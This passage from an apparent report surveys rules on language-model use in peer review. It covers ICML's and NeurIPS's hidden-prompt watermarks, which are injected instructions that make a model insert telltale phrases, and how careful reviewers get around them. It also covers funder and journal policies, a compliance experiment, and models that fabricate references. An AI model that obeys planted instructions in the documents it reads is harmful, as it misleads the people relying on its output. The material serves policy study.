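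The watermark is therefore better suited to enforcing rules about uploading than rules about judgement. If a conference lets reviewers polish their drafts with a chatbot but forbids them to give it the paper, reviewers who paste in only their own text will never trigger the watermark. This avoids the false accusations that make polishing rules hard to enforce with a detector. Where uploading is allowed, however, the watermark cannot expose a reviewer who has a model write criticisms and then says that it only helped with the reading.

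The method also misses careful users. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless reviewers, who give the file to a model and copy the answer. The method was publicly known for almost the entire review period. Models that ignored the instruction account for few of the missed cases. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time, so the 795 flagged reviews probably represent fewer than about 1,000 reviews copied this way. Yet 22.5% of the reviewers surveyed under the ban admitted using a model. The 1.5% is best read as a minimum for violations, and a review without the phrases may still have been written with a model.

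### Who pays for a reviewer's violation

Most machine-learning papers have several authors, so ICML's penalty also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Authors had to nominate a reciprocal reviewer for every paper, and ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allowed the chairs to reject all of a reviewer's own submissions, regardless of merit, for breaking the rules on language models. In a blog post on its new procedures, ICML warned the leaders of research groups that they could lose every paper carrying their name if a co-author abused peer review, even if they knew nothing about it. However, the organizers rejected only the papers for which the offender was the designated reciprocal reviewer.

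There is a reasonable case for this penalty. Reviewers are unpaid and anonymous, so a conference has few other penalties they would notice. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. Under ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, authors who insisted that no reviewer use a model on their paper also had to be willing to review without one. Co-authors have some say in whom they nominate, so the threat gives them a reason to choose a conscientious colleague.

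But co-authors can't supervise a colleague's reviewing, because reviews are confidential and the reviewer would break another rule by showing them. A doctoral student could lose a year's main publication because a collaborator at another university pasted one review from a chatbot. The penalty also depends little on how serious the offence is. A team could lose its paper over one flagged review, while a reviewer with several flagged reviews and no reciprocal duty lost only the reviews and perhaps a place in the reviewer pool. ICML could have barred the offenders from submitting for a year and let their co-authors nominate someone else, though it would then have had to find new reviewers at short notice.

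Punishing co-authors requires, at a minimum, near certainty that the reviewer broke the rule. ICML had much stronger evidence than a detector would have provided, because the chance of any false match was 0.0001 and a person checked each case. In the hypothetical conference, each of the 93 wrongly flagged reviewers could have had a paper rejected, which would have punished all its authors.

NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers in 2026 to enforce a rule against uploading the papers to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that some reviewers found the instructions and objected. The computer scientist Sören Auer argued that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML effort and worked on both the watermark and the detector study, replied that the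 measure had some of the strongest support he had ever seen, because researchers were tired of reviews copied from chatbots. ICML's reviewers had at least chosen or accepted the rule that ICML's trap enforced.

A more practical problem is that reviewers who notice the instructions may penalize the papers for them. Auer initially rejected the first paper he was reviewing because he thought its authors had planted the instruction to manipulate a machine reviewer, and he changed his mind only when he found one in a second paper. The NeurIPS organizers say they tell reviewers who contact them about the instructions not to penalize the papers, but this doesn't help when a reviewer never gets in touch.

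Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four papers she was assigned to review. People already use the phrases that The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS, such as "The claims of the paper", without being instructed to. If NeurIPS used the same phrases in every paper, Rao and colleagues' guarantee would not apply, because it depends on a separate random draw for each paper. A reviewer who habitually writes "The claims of the paper" would then match every time. The organizers declined to discuss the details, saying that doing so would make the method less effective.

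## What journals, conferences and funders allow

Journals, conferences and funders have very different rules on whether reviewers may use language models. Some forbid any use. Some allow reviewers to polish their writing with a model, others allow more if the reviewer discloses it, and a few mainly restrict which software may receive the manuscript. They justify these rules by confidentiality, the reviewer's personal responsibility for the judgement, or the quality of the review.

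The reason for a rule matters most when its wording doesn't settle a case. For example, running a model on the reviewer's own computer satisfies an organization that cares only about confidentiality, but not one that wants the reviewer to do the thinking.

The European Research Council (ERC), a large public funder of basic research, places two separate restrictions on reviewers in *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, issued on 23 March 2026. They may not delegate the evaluation, so they cannot ask an AI system to understand or assess a proposal. They also may not send any part of a proposal to an external system.

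In its examples, the ERC forbids reviewers from having a local model summarize a proposal so that they can avoid reading it in full. Using a local model this way discloses nothing, but the ERC says that understanding the whole proposal is a core part of the job. It also forbids having a model write the first draft of a review, even if the reviewer revises it, though Porsdam Mann and colleagues accept this use. Reviewers also may not ask a model whether a finished review is missing something important. This last ban goes further than the accountability argument requires, at least for a reviewer who checks the suggestion, but the ERC considers deciding what is important to be part of the evaluator's judgement.

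The ERC prefers reviewers' own bullet points, but it lets them use a secure local tool to expand those points into paragraphs, provided the tool adds no new judgements. In Saha and colleagues' test, the detector Pangram labelled most reviews expanded in this way as machine-written, so an ERC reviewer could follow the rules and still appear to have broken them.

### Outright bans

On 23 June 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) barred reviewers from using language models to analyse applications or formulate critiques (*The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited*, 2023). Reviewers break the rule if they share an application's "original concepts" with an online tool, even if they copy none of its text. They also may not share content from a critique, so pasting only their own comments into a chatbot to fix the grammar is a breach. Reviewers and members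 of the advisory councils must sign an agreement to comply. NIH may make an exception for technology that a reviewer needs for accessibility, but the reviewer must tell the officer in charge before using it.

NIH bans the use of AI to analyse applications, citing confidentiality, but makes no exception for models run locally. It has had reason to look for ways to reduce the work of review. By September 2026 it had more than 35,000 applications under review for a single round of council meetings, already above its previous record of 33,640, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). It responded by having most panels discuss 30–35% of applications instead of about half, and by replacing the narrative summary of each discussion with a few bullet points. None of the changes it listed involved AI.

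IOP Publishing does not allow AI in peer review either, on the grounds that generative models can't meet the required ethical, legal and scholarly standards (Library Learning Space, 15 September 2025). Because these standards cover more than confidentiality, a tool with better privacy would not be enough to lift the ban.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, holds that an AI tool can't be an author, a position IOP cites in Research Information's *Navigating the future of peer review in the age of generative AI*. This doesn't settle whether a person may use a model for a review and sign the result. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) notes in its account of a COPE forum that most of the attention since 2023 had gone to authors, and that the discussion was only then moving to editors and reviewers.

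AJMC's *How Medical Journals Are Grappling With AI in Peer Review* describes a late-2024 count of the top 100 medical journals, in which 46 prohibited AI in peer review, 32 allowed limited use and 22 gave no guidance.

The conservative half of ICML's 2026 policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing but excused inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers. Without such an exception, nearly every reviewer would break a ban, because search engines now often show an AI-generated answer above their results.

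### Polishing and its limits

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, launched its policy *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* in September 2024 and still had it on its website in July 2026. The policy allows assessors to use generative AI only to refine the language of a review. They must not enter any part of the application into an AI tool, or ask one to understand, summarize or evaluate it. They also must not speculate in their assessment about whether the applicant used AI.

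*A new chapter for JACMP* (Rong and Reiser, 2026), an editorial by the journal's editors-in-chief, quotes a similar rule for the journals of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). Reviewers may have a model polish only text that they wrote themselves and "contains no manuscript content or identifiable details".

Few useful criticisms meet that condition. If a reviewer writes that the 12 patients who left the trial belong in the main analysis, the sentence reveals part of the design and one of the results. Taken literally, the rule lets the reviewer use a model to polish a remark that the statistics section is hard to follow, but not the objection about the patients, unless they remove the details first and put them back afterwards. The ERC avoids this problem by allowing secure local tools, but the AAPM's ban on entering manuscript content into a model has no such exception.

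Elsevier lets reviewers use AI to improve the language, clarity and structure of a report they have written, but tells them not to share the manuscript (*Using AI in peer review with confidence*). Springer Nature, Wiley and Taylor & Francis also forbid uploads to public AI platforms and restrict reviewers to supportive tasks such as polishing, which they must fully disclose, according to the careers site Academic Jobs. IOP Publishing also says most publishers ban uploading. Policies differ more on how far polishing may go. Using AI to improve a report's structure, as Elsevier allows, is close to asking a model to suggest an outline, which ICML forbids even under its permissive policy.

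Some organizations have relaxed their bans to let reviewers edit their writing with AI. The Australian Research Council banned generative AI in peer review in July 2023 after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written, according to STM Publishing News' *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*. Its revised policy lets assessors use AI to correct the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of drafts, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI policy updated by Australian Research Council*. Assessors still may not use AI to help form an opinion of an application, and the council will ask them what AI they used.

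Wellcome, a British charity that funds health research, allows a little more. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in our grant application process* lets reviewers use models for "side tasks", including finding existing methods and checking whether somebody has already done the research, as long as they don't enter the application itself. But a question specific enough to show whether an idea is new will often reveal the idea, which NIH's rule about original concepts would forbid.

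Journal editors agree less about polishing than these rules suggest. De Cassai, Dost and colleagues (2026) report the RULE-AP consensus in *Responsible use of large language models in manuscript authorship, peer review*. They recruited 53 editors-in-chief of anaesthesia and pain medicine journals, some of whom sent delegates. They used the Delphi method, in which panel members rate statements anonymously over several rounds while the organizers revise the wording. Strong consensus required at least 80% of the panel to rate a statement 7 or more out of 9, with a median of at least 8 and little spread. Ordinary consensus required 70% and a median of 7.

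The panel reached strong consensus that machine-generated reports are unacceptable, that reviewers should disclose any use of a model, and that confidential manuscripts belong only in secure systems that the journal has approved. It reached only ordinary consensus that reviewers may use a model to improve their wording, or use summaries from an approved model when sorting manuscripts.

The panel says it rejects machine-generated reports because they breach confidentiality. That reason doesn't apply to reports from the secure systems the panel accepts, but De Cassai and colleagues give another: they insist that human judgement must remain central. They acknowledge that the panel included no specialists in AI or ethics and that only 36% of eligible journals took part. The result is a fair record of what one group of editors would accept, but it isn't evidence that such rules work.

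### Assistance that the reviewer discloses

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, added a section on AI in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). In *Use of AI by Reviewers*, ICMJE asks reviewers to follow the journal's policy or get permission before using AI, and to disclose what they use. Reviewers for a journal with no policy therefore need to get permission first.

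ICMJE is less clear about who can permit an upload to a system that might not keep the manuscript confidential. Its advice to reviewers leaves the decision to the journal, but its general principles, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, require the authors' explicit permission. ICML, unusually, has let authors choose.

In 2023, the JAMA Network's medical journals began requiring reviewers to answer questions about AI use, according to Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. A compulsory question is a modest improvement on a general duty to disclose, because a reviewer who wants to hide AI use has to lie rather than stay silent.

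For its 2026 conference, ICLR did not prohibit machine-written reviews, provided that reviewers disclosed them and made no false claims. Its program chairs warned that generating a review from scratch could also breach the paper's confidentiality. After complaints about the reviews, the chairs asked authors to send area chairs confidential evidence of false claims or fabricated references. They were stricter with authors than with reviewers, saying they would reject papers for extensive undisclosed use of a model but concentrating on very poor reports when dealing with reviewers.

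For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a model to generate or edit any part of a review to also file their original, self-written assessment of the paper and their exchanges with the model. If they polished the text over several rounds, ICLR asks for what they typed in each round. The same rule covers area chairs who write meta-reviews, the summaries that accompany their recommendations. Authors don't see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check the review. ICLR treats it as misrepresentation if a model wrote the original assessment, or if the assessment and the final review differ substantially.

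This requirement lets chairs compare a reviewer's rough notes with the finished review, which gives them evidence that no detector can provide. The model probably supplied only the wording if both contain the same four objections, and more than the wording if the notes contain one objection and the review contains eight. The requirement also makes polishing a review with a model inconvenient, apparently on purpose, since ICLR suggests that reviewers consider submitting their original text instead.

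Like other disclosure rules, this one depends on honesty. A dishonest reviewer can deny using a model, or have it write convincing rough notes too, so most of the extra work falls on honest reviewers.

PREreview publishes reviews of preprints, which are already public, so confidentiality is hardly a concern. Sansing (2026), in *Navigating the use of AI in PREreviews*, explains that the site revised its policy in October after finding reviews that seemed to involve undeclared AI, and reviewers who declared their AI use properly but published several reviews very quickly. PREreview now puts an "AI-supported review" label near the top of any review with declared AI use and releases the review into the public domain. It also leaves the review off the reviewer's record at ORCID, a registry that researchers use to list their work.

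Withholding the credit is a sensible response to people who publish reviews in bulk to build a record, though it also gives them a reason not to declare that they used a model. PREreview does not require reviewers to declare occasional polishing of a few sentences, because it fears that a declaration would prejudice readers against reviewers writing in a second language. Reviewers who use a model to polish or translate a whole review must declare it. The policy is not entirely consistent about heavier use. Sansing writes that reviewers should never give a model a whole preprint and ask for a review, but also lists asking a model to review a preprint among the uses to declare.

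### Approved tools

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) restricts which generative AI tools reviewers use more than what they use them for. Its *Notice to Research Community* (14 December 2023) prohibited reviewers from uploading proposals or review records to "non-approved" generative AI tools. NSF treats anything uploaded to a tool outside its firewall as having entered the public domain, and it judged that no generative AI of the time met its confidentiality standards. The policy therefore began as a ban on all such uploads, which NSF could relax by approving a tool. Reviewers may still give a chatbot information that is already public.

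Under its permissive policy, ICML let reviewers use any tool whose provider did not train on what they uploaded and limited how long it kept the data. Institutional subscriptions qualified, as did consumer accounts whose owners had opted out of training. ICML admitted that this definition of privacy was an oversimplification. NeurIPS was stricter in 2026, with a rule against uploading papers to chatbots.

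Besides its condition on tools, ICML limited what reviewers could use them for. Reviewers could ask a model to explain parts of a paper but not, for example, to summarize it. ICML also recommended that reviewers read the paper with the model's help, write their own summary, criticisms and verdict without it, and then return to it only for polishing. Under its 2027 rule, ICLR in effect asks for proof that a reviewer did the second step alone.

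### When the funder uses the machine

Funders that forbid reviewers to upload applications to AI tools sometimes process the same applications with AI themselves. Seven British organizations, including UKRI, Wellcome and Cancer Research UK, revised their common position in June 2026. The Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement* still bars reviewers from entering applications into generative AI tools, but allows funders to do so with tools they have checked for security. This is consistent if confidentiality is the concern, because the funder controls the contract. The funders also state that they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. Wellcome lets its staff use such tools to check whether an application is eligible or within a scheme's remit, but not to assess its quality.

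Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona in which algorithms look for immature proposals before peer review and recommend their removal to a human overseer. According to Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, the foundation uses three algorithms trained on successful past applications. In one round of biomedical proposals, the foundation rejected 76 at this stage and sent 638 to specialists, of which it funded 34.

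That is a success rate of 5.3%, so if the 76 had been as good as the rest, about four would have won funding. The true number is probably lower, since both the software and a person rated these proposals weak, but nobody can check because they never reached peer review. Training the software on past winners could also count against a good proposal that resembles none of them.

Other funders use automated tools for less consequential tasks. Technopolis Group reports that the Swiss National Science Foundation uses machine learning to match reviewers with proposals and to analyse their reports, but leaves judgements of merit to people. Technopolis also cites evidence from an Indian national programme that automated screening could exclude promising proposals before any expert saw them. *Funding by Algorithm*, a 2025 handbook from the Research on Research Institute, includes the Swiss and Spanish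 systems among its case studies. NSF lists a tool, not yet in use, that would find earlier proposals similar to a new one. One purpose is to help staff decide whether to return an unrevised resubmission without review.

The "la Caixa" Foundation's 2026 guidelines for health research grants let evaluators use AI only for translation and grammar, but the foundation runs its own automated tool on submitted reports to look for errors and inconsistencies. The evaluator decides whether to act on what it finds. An ERC reviewer who asked a model for similar feedback might be breaking the rules if they went beyond errors and asked about missing points.

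### One proof under four rules

Suppose a reviewer can't follow one step in a proof. They paste the manuscript into a chatbot, ask whether the step is valid, and get the reply that it fails when a certain quantity is zero. They confirm this by hand and report the error in their own words. The table shows how four of the rules would apply. For the ERC, we assume the proof is part of a grant proposal.

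| Rule | Consumer chatbot | Model on the reviewer's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| AAPM journals | Banned | Banned |
| ERC | Banned as a breach of confidentiality and as delegation | Banned as delegation |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Upload allowed if the account is opted out of training; the question is probably banned | Upload allowed; the question is probably banned |
| ICLR 2027 | Probably allowed if the reviewer discloses it and the paper stays confidential | Probably allowed if the reviewer discloses it |

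In the ICML case, whether the question is allowed depends on how the reviewer phrases it. The reviewer may ask the model why the step follows from the one before it, which is a clarifying question, but not whether the step is valid, which asks the model to find a weakness. If the answer to the permitted question is that the step doesn't follow, the reviewer has learned of the same error without breaking the rule.

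At ICLR, the reviewer would have to disclose the check. It is less clear that they would have to file their original assessment and the exchange, since they wrote the objection themselves. Filing both would still be wise, because chairs who compared earlier notes with the final review would find a serious new objection and might wonder where it came from.

The author would receive the same correct objection, verified by the reviewer, under all four rules. An organization concerned only with the quality of reviews would have no complaint. The AAPM and the ERC would treat the reviewer's use of a language model as a breach whatever the result, because their rules protect the manuscript or the division of labour.

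### What organizations can do to a reviewer

The penalties depend less on how serious the offence is than on what the organization has to withhold.

| Organization | Stated consequence |
|---|---|
| IOP Publishing | May withdraw or redact the report, with the reviewer's knowledge |
| Australian Research Council | May remove the assessment |
| PREreview | Investigates undeclared use as a violation of its code of conduct |
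| ICML 2026 | May reject the reviewer's own submissions |
| ICLR 2027 | May reject all the reviewer's papers or restrict future submissions |
| UKRI | May bar the person from reviewing or applying, even indefinitely, and may end or reclaim funding |

A journal can do little to penalize a volunteer reviewer who may never submit a paper there. If it removes the reviewer's report, the editor also loses a review, and the authors may wait several weeks while the editor finds a replacement. Conferences and funders have more power because many of their reviewers also want a paper accepted or a grant renewed. UKRI's penalties are by far the heaviest, but it reserves them for cases in which an inquiry upholds at least part of an allegation of research misconduct.

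NSF can also rely on the law, since its reviewers count as special government employees and sign a confidentiality pledge. According to Monmouth University's summary, NSF's revised definition of research misconduct covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism committed with AI tools, and applies to people who review proposals as well as those who write them. A reviewer who passed on false evidence generated by a model might therefore face a misconduct inquiry even without uploading anything confidential.

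The RULE-AP editors agreed strongly that prohibited use of a model is a serious breach. The sanctions they named, rejecting or retracting the manuscript, make sense when the author is at fault, but would punish the author instead of the reviewer when the reviewer is at fault.

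## Whether a ban changes reviewing in practice

A ban on language models achieves little if reviewers ignore it, or if they obey it and write much the same reviews as before. Kim and colleagues tested for both at ICML 2026. Working with the organizers, they randomly assigned papers and reviewers to either the conference's ban or its permissive policy, which let reviewers use models to help understand papers and polish text but not to criticize the work. They then surveyed the reviewers anonymously.

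### What authors and reviewers chose

ICML banned language models in 2025. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organizers surveyed past reviewers before deciding on the 2026 rules. In one survey, with only 74 replies, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a ban and about 30% under a permissive policy. About half said they would require a ban for their own papers. Around 40% said that losing a model's help with writing would hamper them and might make them opt out of reviewing. The organizers concluded that any single policy would alienate a large part of the field, so they offered two policies.

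Support for a ban was lower when people chose a policy for real papers than in the small survey. Authors required a ban for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%) and allowed the permissive policy for the other 16,877. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% would accept either. The survey may have attracted people with strong views. Authors who required a ban also had to be willing to review without a model themselves, which may have deterred some, though the survey had reminded people of this condition.

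ICML placed 63% of reviewers under the ban, and most of them would have accepted either policy. Papers whose authors required the ban got only reviewers working under it, while other papers could get a mix of reviewers from both policies.

### Two random draws

The first draw covered the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy. The organizers switched a random 10% (1,686) to the ban and left the other 15,191 as they were. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have been about equally good at the start.

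However, the groups differed in their reviewers as well as their rules. A switched paper could go to someone who had asked for the ban but not to someone who preferred the permissive policy. The papers that were not switched also got many reviews from people under the ban. At the conference's average of 3.8 reviews per paper, the roughly 34,000 reviews written under the permissive policy would be only about three-fifths of the total for those 15,191 papers.

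The second draw dealt with both problems. Among reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. By chance, 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group, which allowed a comparison between reviews of the same paper under different policies. These reviewers may not be typical in field or seniority, but neither group had chosen its policy.

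### Almost the same scores and decisions

| Outcome | Papers switched to the ban | Papers left under the permissive policy | Difference within the same paper (permissive minus ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 |
| Quality rating (standardized) | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.007 |

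The difference in acceptance rates has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a large effect on a paper's chances is very unlikely. But a policy could lead reviewers to favour different papers, or better ones, without changing the overall rate.

Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy, and area chairs rated them slightly higher in the comparison between papers. The chairs scored each review from 0 to 6, and ICML did not show them which policy the reviewer was following. To adjust for harsh and lenient chairs, Kim and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from −2.5 to 2.5 that measures how far each review was above or below that chair's usual rating.

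On that scale the permissive policy's advantage was 0.08, and length explains part of it. An extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 higher, so 250 extra characters would correspond to about 0.05. Adjusting for length reduced the advantage to 0.04. Chairs may simply prefer longer reviews. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews padded with text that added nothing useful.

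The advantage disappears when reviews of the same paper are compared, but this doesn't rule it out. Only 560 papers had ratings for both groups, and the margin of error of about 0.1 is wide enough to allow a gain of 0.08. The reviews may have looked slightly better, but nobody checked their criticisms against the papers, so it is unknown whether they were more accurate. The lowest mark on the rating scale also covers reviews that appear to be fully machine-written, so a chair could mark down a correct review because of its style.

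### How many reviewers obeyed

Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on a sample of the reviews. It labelled 52.2% of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written, against 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. The rest it labelled machine-written or mixed. The share varied with what the reviewers had wanted:

| Reviewer's preference | Policy the reviewer worked under | Reviews labelled human-written |
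|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ban | 59.0% |
| Either | Ban | 47.4% |
| Either | Permissive | 37.0% |
| Permissive | Permissive | 29.0% |

Among reviewers in the second random draw, 48.2% of reviews looked fully human-written under the ban, compared with 35.4% under the permissive policy. So the ban did change behaviour, raising the share by about 13 percentage points, give or take six. But roughly half of the reviews under the ban still looked at least partly machine-written, including about four in ten of those by people who had asked for the ban.

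The survey, held in July 2026, gives a lower figure. Of 732 reviewers who said they had worked under the ban, 165 (22.5%) admitted using a model. Of 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) admitted at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade.

The 22.5% figure is probably too low. The 1,311 reviewers who responded were about 7% of the total, and the organizers had excluded anyone they had identified through the watermark. ICML's review form had also required reviewers to affirm that they had followed their policy, so anyone who admitted use in the anonymous survey was also admitting to a false statement. Winners of ICML's Gold award for reviewing were overrepresented among respondents, but correcting for this raised the estimate only to 23.3%.

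Pangram's figure is also uncertain. The ban exempted ordinary grammar checkers, and tests by Saha and colleagues suggest that these could account for some of the gap, but not most of it. In the same tests, Pangram classified most polished reviews as human-written, so it may also have missed violations. The true rate is probably well above what reviewers admitted. Agarwal and colleagues thought their earlier survey pointed to non-compliance that was "non-negligible, but not rampant", though they warned against trusting answers to a hypothetical question.

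### Why reviewers broke the rules

Reviewers who thought they might sometimes have used a model inappropriately mostly blamed their workload, a lack of time or uncertainty about what counted as appropriate. A few described the loss of judgement that critics of machine reviewing worry about. One said that a model had sometimes influenced them to change their final verdict, and another no longer felt that their review was completely their own.

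The uncertainty is understandable given what people did under the permissive policy. The most common forbidden use was brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), followed by drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). But 40.7% had used a model to check technical correctness and 22.8% to expand their notes into full text, and the policy didn't explicitly mention either use.

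The rules for area chairs were even less clear. Kim and colleagues write that the chairs received no specific guidance on using models. Of the 160 who responded, 75 (46.9%) had used one, mostly to polish their writing or to pull several reviews together. Yet under ICML's instructions to area chairs, generative AI "is not permitted in any form" in their work. If those instructions applied throughout, nearly half of the responding chairs broke a ban, though Kim and colleagues did not count it as one.

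The ban did restrain reviewers who were inclined to follow it. Of the 609 who explained why they hadn't used a model, 61.7% cited the policy. About a fifth doubted the models' ability, and a similar share wanted to protect their own judgement or responsibility. Only 11.8% objected on principle, saying that peers should do the reviewing.

### What the survey's respondents want next

Respondents broadly supported the three main uses that the permissive policy had allowed: polishing, understanding the paper and finding related work. They were much less willing to let a model draft a review or assess a paper's originality. At least 93% of each group, including reviewers who had not used a model, would allow models for at least one use.

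Kim and colleagues first asked people which policy they would prefer if everyone obeyed the rules. When the researchers dropped that assumption, 723 people described their preferred policy, and only 29 said explicitly that it would change. Some of the 29 wanted a complete ban because they thought any permitted use would gradually expand, while others wanted to allow nearly everything because they thought unenforceable restrictions punish honest reviewers.

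Many respondents would rather penalize reviewers for bad reviews than police their tools, with penalties as severe as a ban of several years on reviewing or submitting. They also suggested that conferences supply an approved model that logs its use, publish worked examples of what is allowed, match papers to reviewers more carefully and assign fewer papers to each person. Assigning fewer papers would address the pressure that reviewers gave as a reason for breaking the rules, but it is the hardest of these changes to make while submissions keep growing.

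More than half of the 1,457 respondents supported a trial of official machine reviews alongside the human ones, either with authors opting in (31.7%) or on every paper (22.2%). Another 29.9% were against a trial, and the rest were unsure.

### Why the small effects are hard to interpret

The experiment compared reviewers given different rules. Many broke the ban, and some under the permissive policy used no model, so the results are much weaker evidence about the effect of using a model than about the effect of the rules.

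Suppose that using a model raises a reviewer's score by half a point, a serious distortion on a six-point scale. If the ban stops only 13 reviewers in 100 from using one, it lowers the average score by 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.065. The researchers could easily have missed a difference that small, because the margin of error within papers was about 0.07. The survey suggests that the ban reduced use much more, since 77.5% of reviewers under the ban reported no use, compared with 8.5% under the permissive policy. If the ban really stopped 69 reviewers in 100, the same distortion would have lowered the average by about 0.35, which the researchers could hardly have missed.

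What we can infer about models from the near-zero effect on scores depends heavily on which estimate of compliance we accept. The 69-point gap is probably too large for this comparison, because it includes people who had preferred one policy or the other. The 13-point gap may be too small, because Pangram can't detect when a reviewer uses a model only to understand the paper. Kim and colleagues reasonably conclude that the policy changed use too much for noncompliance alone to explain the small effects, but this doesn't rule out moderate effects of the models themselves.

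An average can also hide rare but damaging reviews. In *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a reviewer who won a Gold award for reviews written under the permissive policy says they believe a language model amplified a hostile review of their own paper. The belief may be wrong, but a few hundred such reviews among the 90,822 in the main track would barely change the averages.

Reviewers' impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. Among those who used a model, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews and 57.2% said it had made them more confident, yet reviewers' confidence hardly differed between the policies. The experiment did not measure whether the model saved time, as 76.3% of its users said it did.

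NeurIPS is testing model use more directly in its own 2026 experiment, which assigns reviewers to work with or without a model. The experiment logs every prompt and answer, so researchers can see what help reviewers received. Only reviewers who consent take part, and only on papers whose authors also consent. Consent should improve compliance, though a reviewer assigned to work without a model could still open a chatbot in another window.

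### How each side can use the result

Supporters of bans can say that ICML's ban reduced machine writing without visible harm. Scores, decisions and confidence stayed the same, and the only possible harm was slightly lower ratings of the reviews by area chairs. A conference that values confidentiality, or thinks authors are owed a human reader, can apparently act on those views without making its decisions worse. Supporters need not expect perfect compliance with a ban any more than with other reviewing rules.

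Opponents can point out that the ban brought no visible benefit either. Reviewers who obeyed it gave up any time a model would have saved them, while many others used models anyway. The setting was also favourable for a ban because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to follow the ban. A conference that banned models for everyone would also be applying the ban to the third of reviewers who preferred to use them, and should expect more violations.

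The opponents have a stronger case on enforcement than on outcomes, because the experiment didn't measure accuracy, confidentiality or the variety of criticism, which are among the main things a ban is meant to protect. Some authors simply wanted no machine involvement, though, and a ban fails them if reviewers don't comply. Pangram labelled as human-written only 50.6% of the reviews of papers whose authors had required the ban.

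## False statements and fabricated references in reviews

The ICML experiment did not measure accuracy, but other researchers have checked reviews by people and by models against the papers under review. The errors they found range from invented references to misread tables, and some are much harder for an author or editor to catch than others.

### What reviewers get wrong

The best-known fabricated references in a review come from a journal run by Emerald Publishing. According to Times Higher Education's *‘ChatGPT-generated reading list’ sparks AI peer review debate* (2023), a reviewer rejected a paper by Robin Bauwens, who studies leadership at Tilburg University, and suggested that he read four literature reviews in his own field. Bauwens was baffled that he didn't know any of them, especially as their authors had Dutch names and he works in the Netherlands. Neither the papers nor their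 authors appeared to exist.

The same reviewer had been constructive in three earlier rounds, and Bauwens thought whoever wrote the last report had read the paper. The reviewer may therefore have used a chatbot only to find related work, though nobody established where the list came from. Bauwens called sending authors deliberately false information a form of sabotage, but said a verbal warning would be enough. Carelessness seems more likely than intent. Emerald replied that its reviewers should not use ChatGPT or similar tools.

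A reviewer can also cite a real work but get something about it wrong. In a mild case found by Biswas and colleagues, one of the machine reviews for the AAAI conference gave a paper's authors and title correctly but named the wrong venue. Misdescribing the work's findings is worse. If a reviewer wrongly claims that an earlier paper already contains the result, the authors have to read that paper closely to defend the novelty of their own.

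Many errors concern the paper under review. One reviewer complained that a method was hard to reproduce because the authors had "only tested" it on Gopher, a language model that outsiders apparently couldn't use. But the authors had also tried it with OPT-6B, using publicly available material, and reported the results in an appendix. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared thousands of comments, including this one, with expert judgements of whether the reviewer was right.

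Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, give further examples from NeurIPS 2024 reviews, which they describe as human-written:

- **A misread figure.** A reviewer wrote that a figure showed only the addition of a single object to an image. It also included a removed object and a changed background.
- **A misread table.** A reviewer praised a method because most of its rivals were slower and less accurate. The paper's table listed several rivals with about 88.6% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for the method.
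- **A false quotation.** The authors had likened an optimistic strategy to "maximax", which aims for the best possible outcome. The reviewer quoted them as writing "minimax", a cautious strategy, and then objected that they seemed to contradict themselves.

Misreading the table made the paper look better than it was. Authors have no reason to correct such a mistake, so it can stay in the review record even when they answer every criticism.

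People make most of these mistakes too, so a false statement is usually poor evidence that a model wrote the review. Invented references are stronger evidence, because a tired reviewer may misread a table but is unlikely to cite four papers that don't exist. Models can also comment on material they weren't given. In *CoCoReviewBench*, Deng, Ke and colleagues (2026) gave models only the text of papers, and every model sometimes criticized the figures, though less than once per 20 papers.

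### Fabricated references are rare in one machine system

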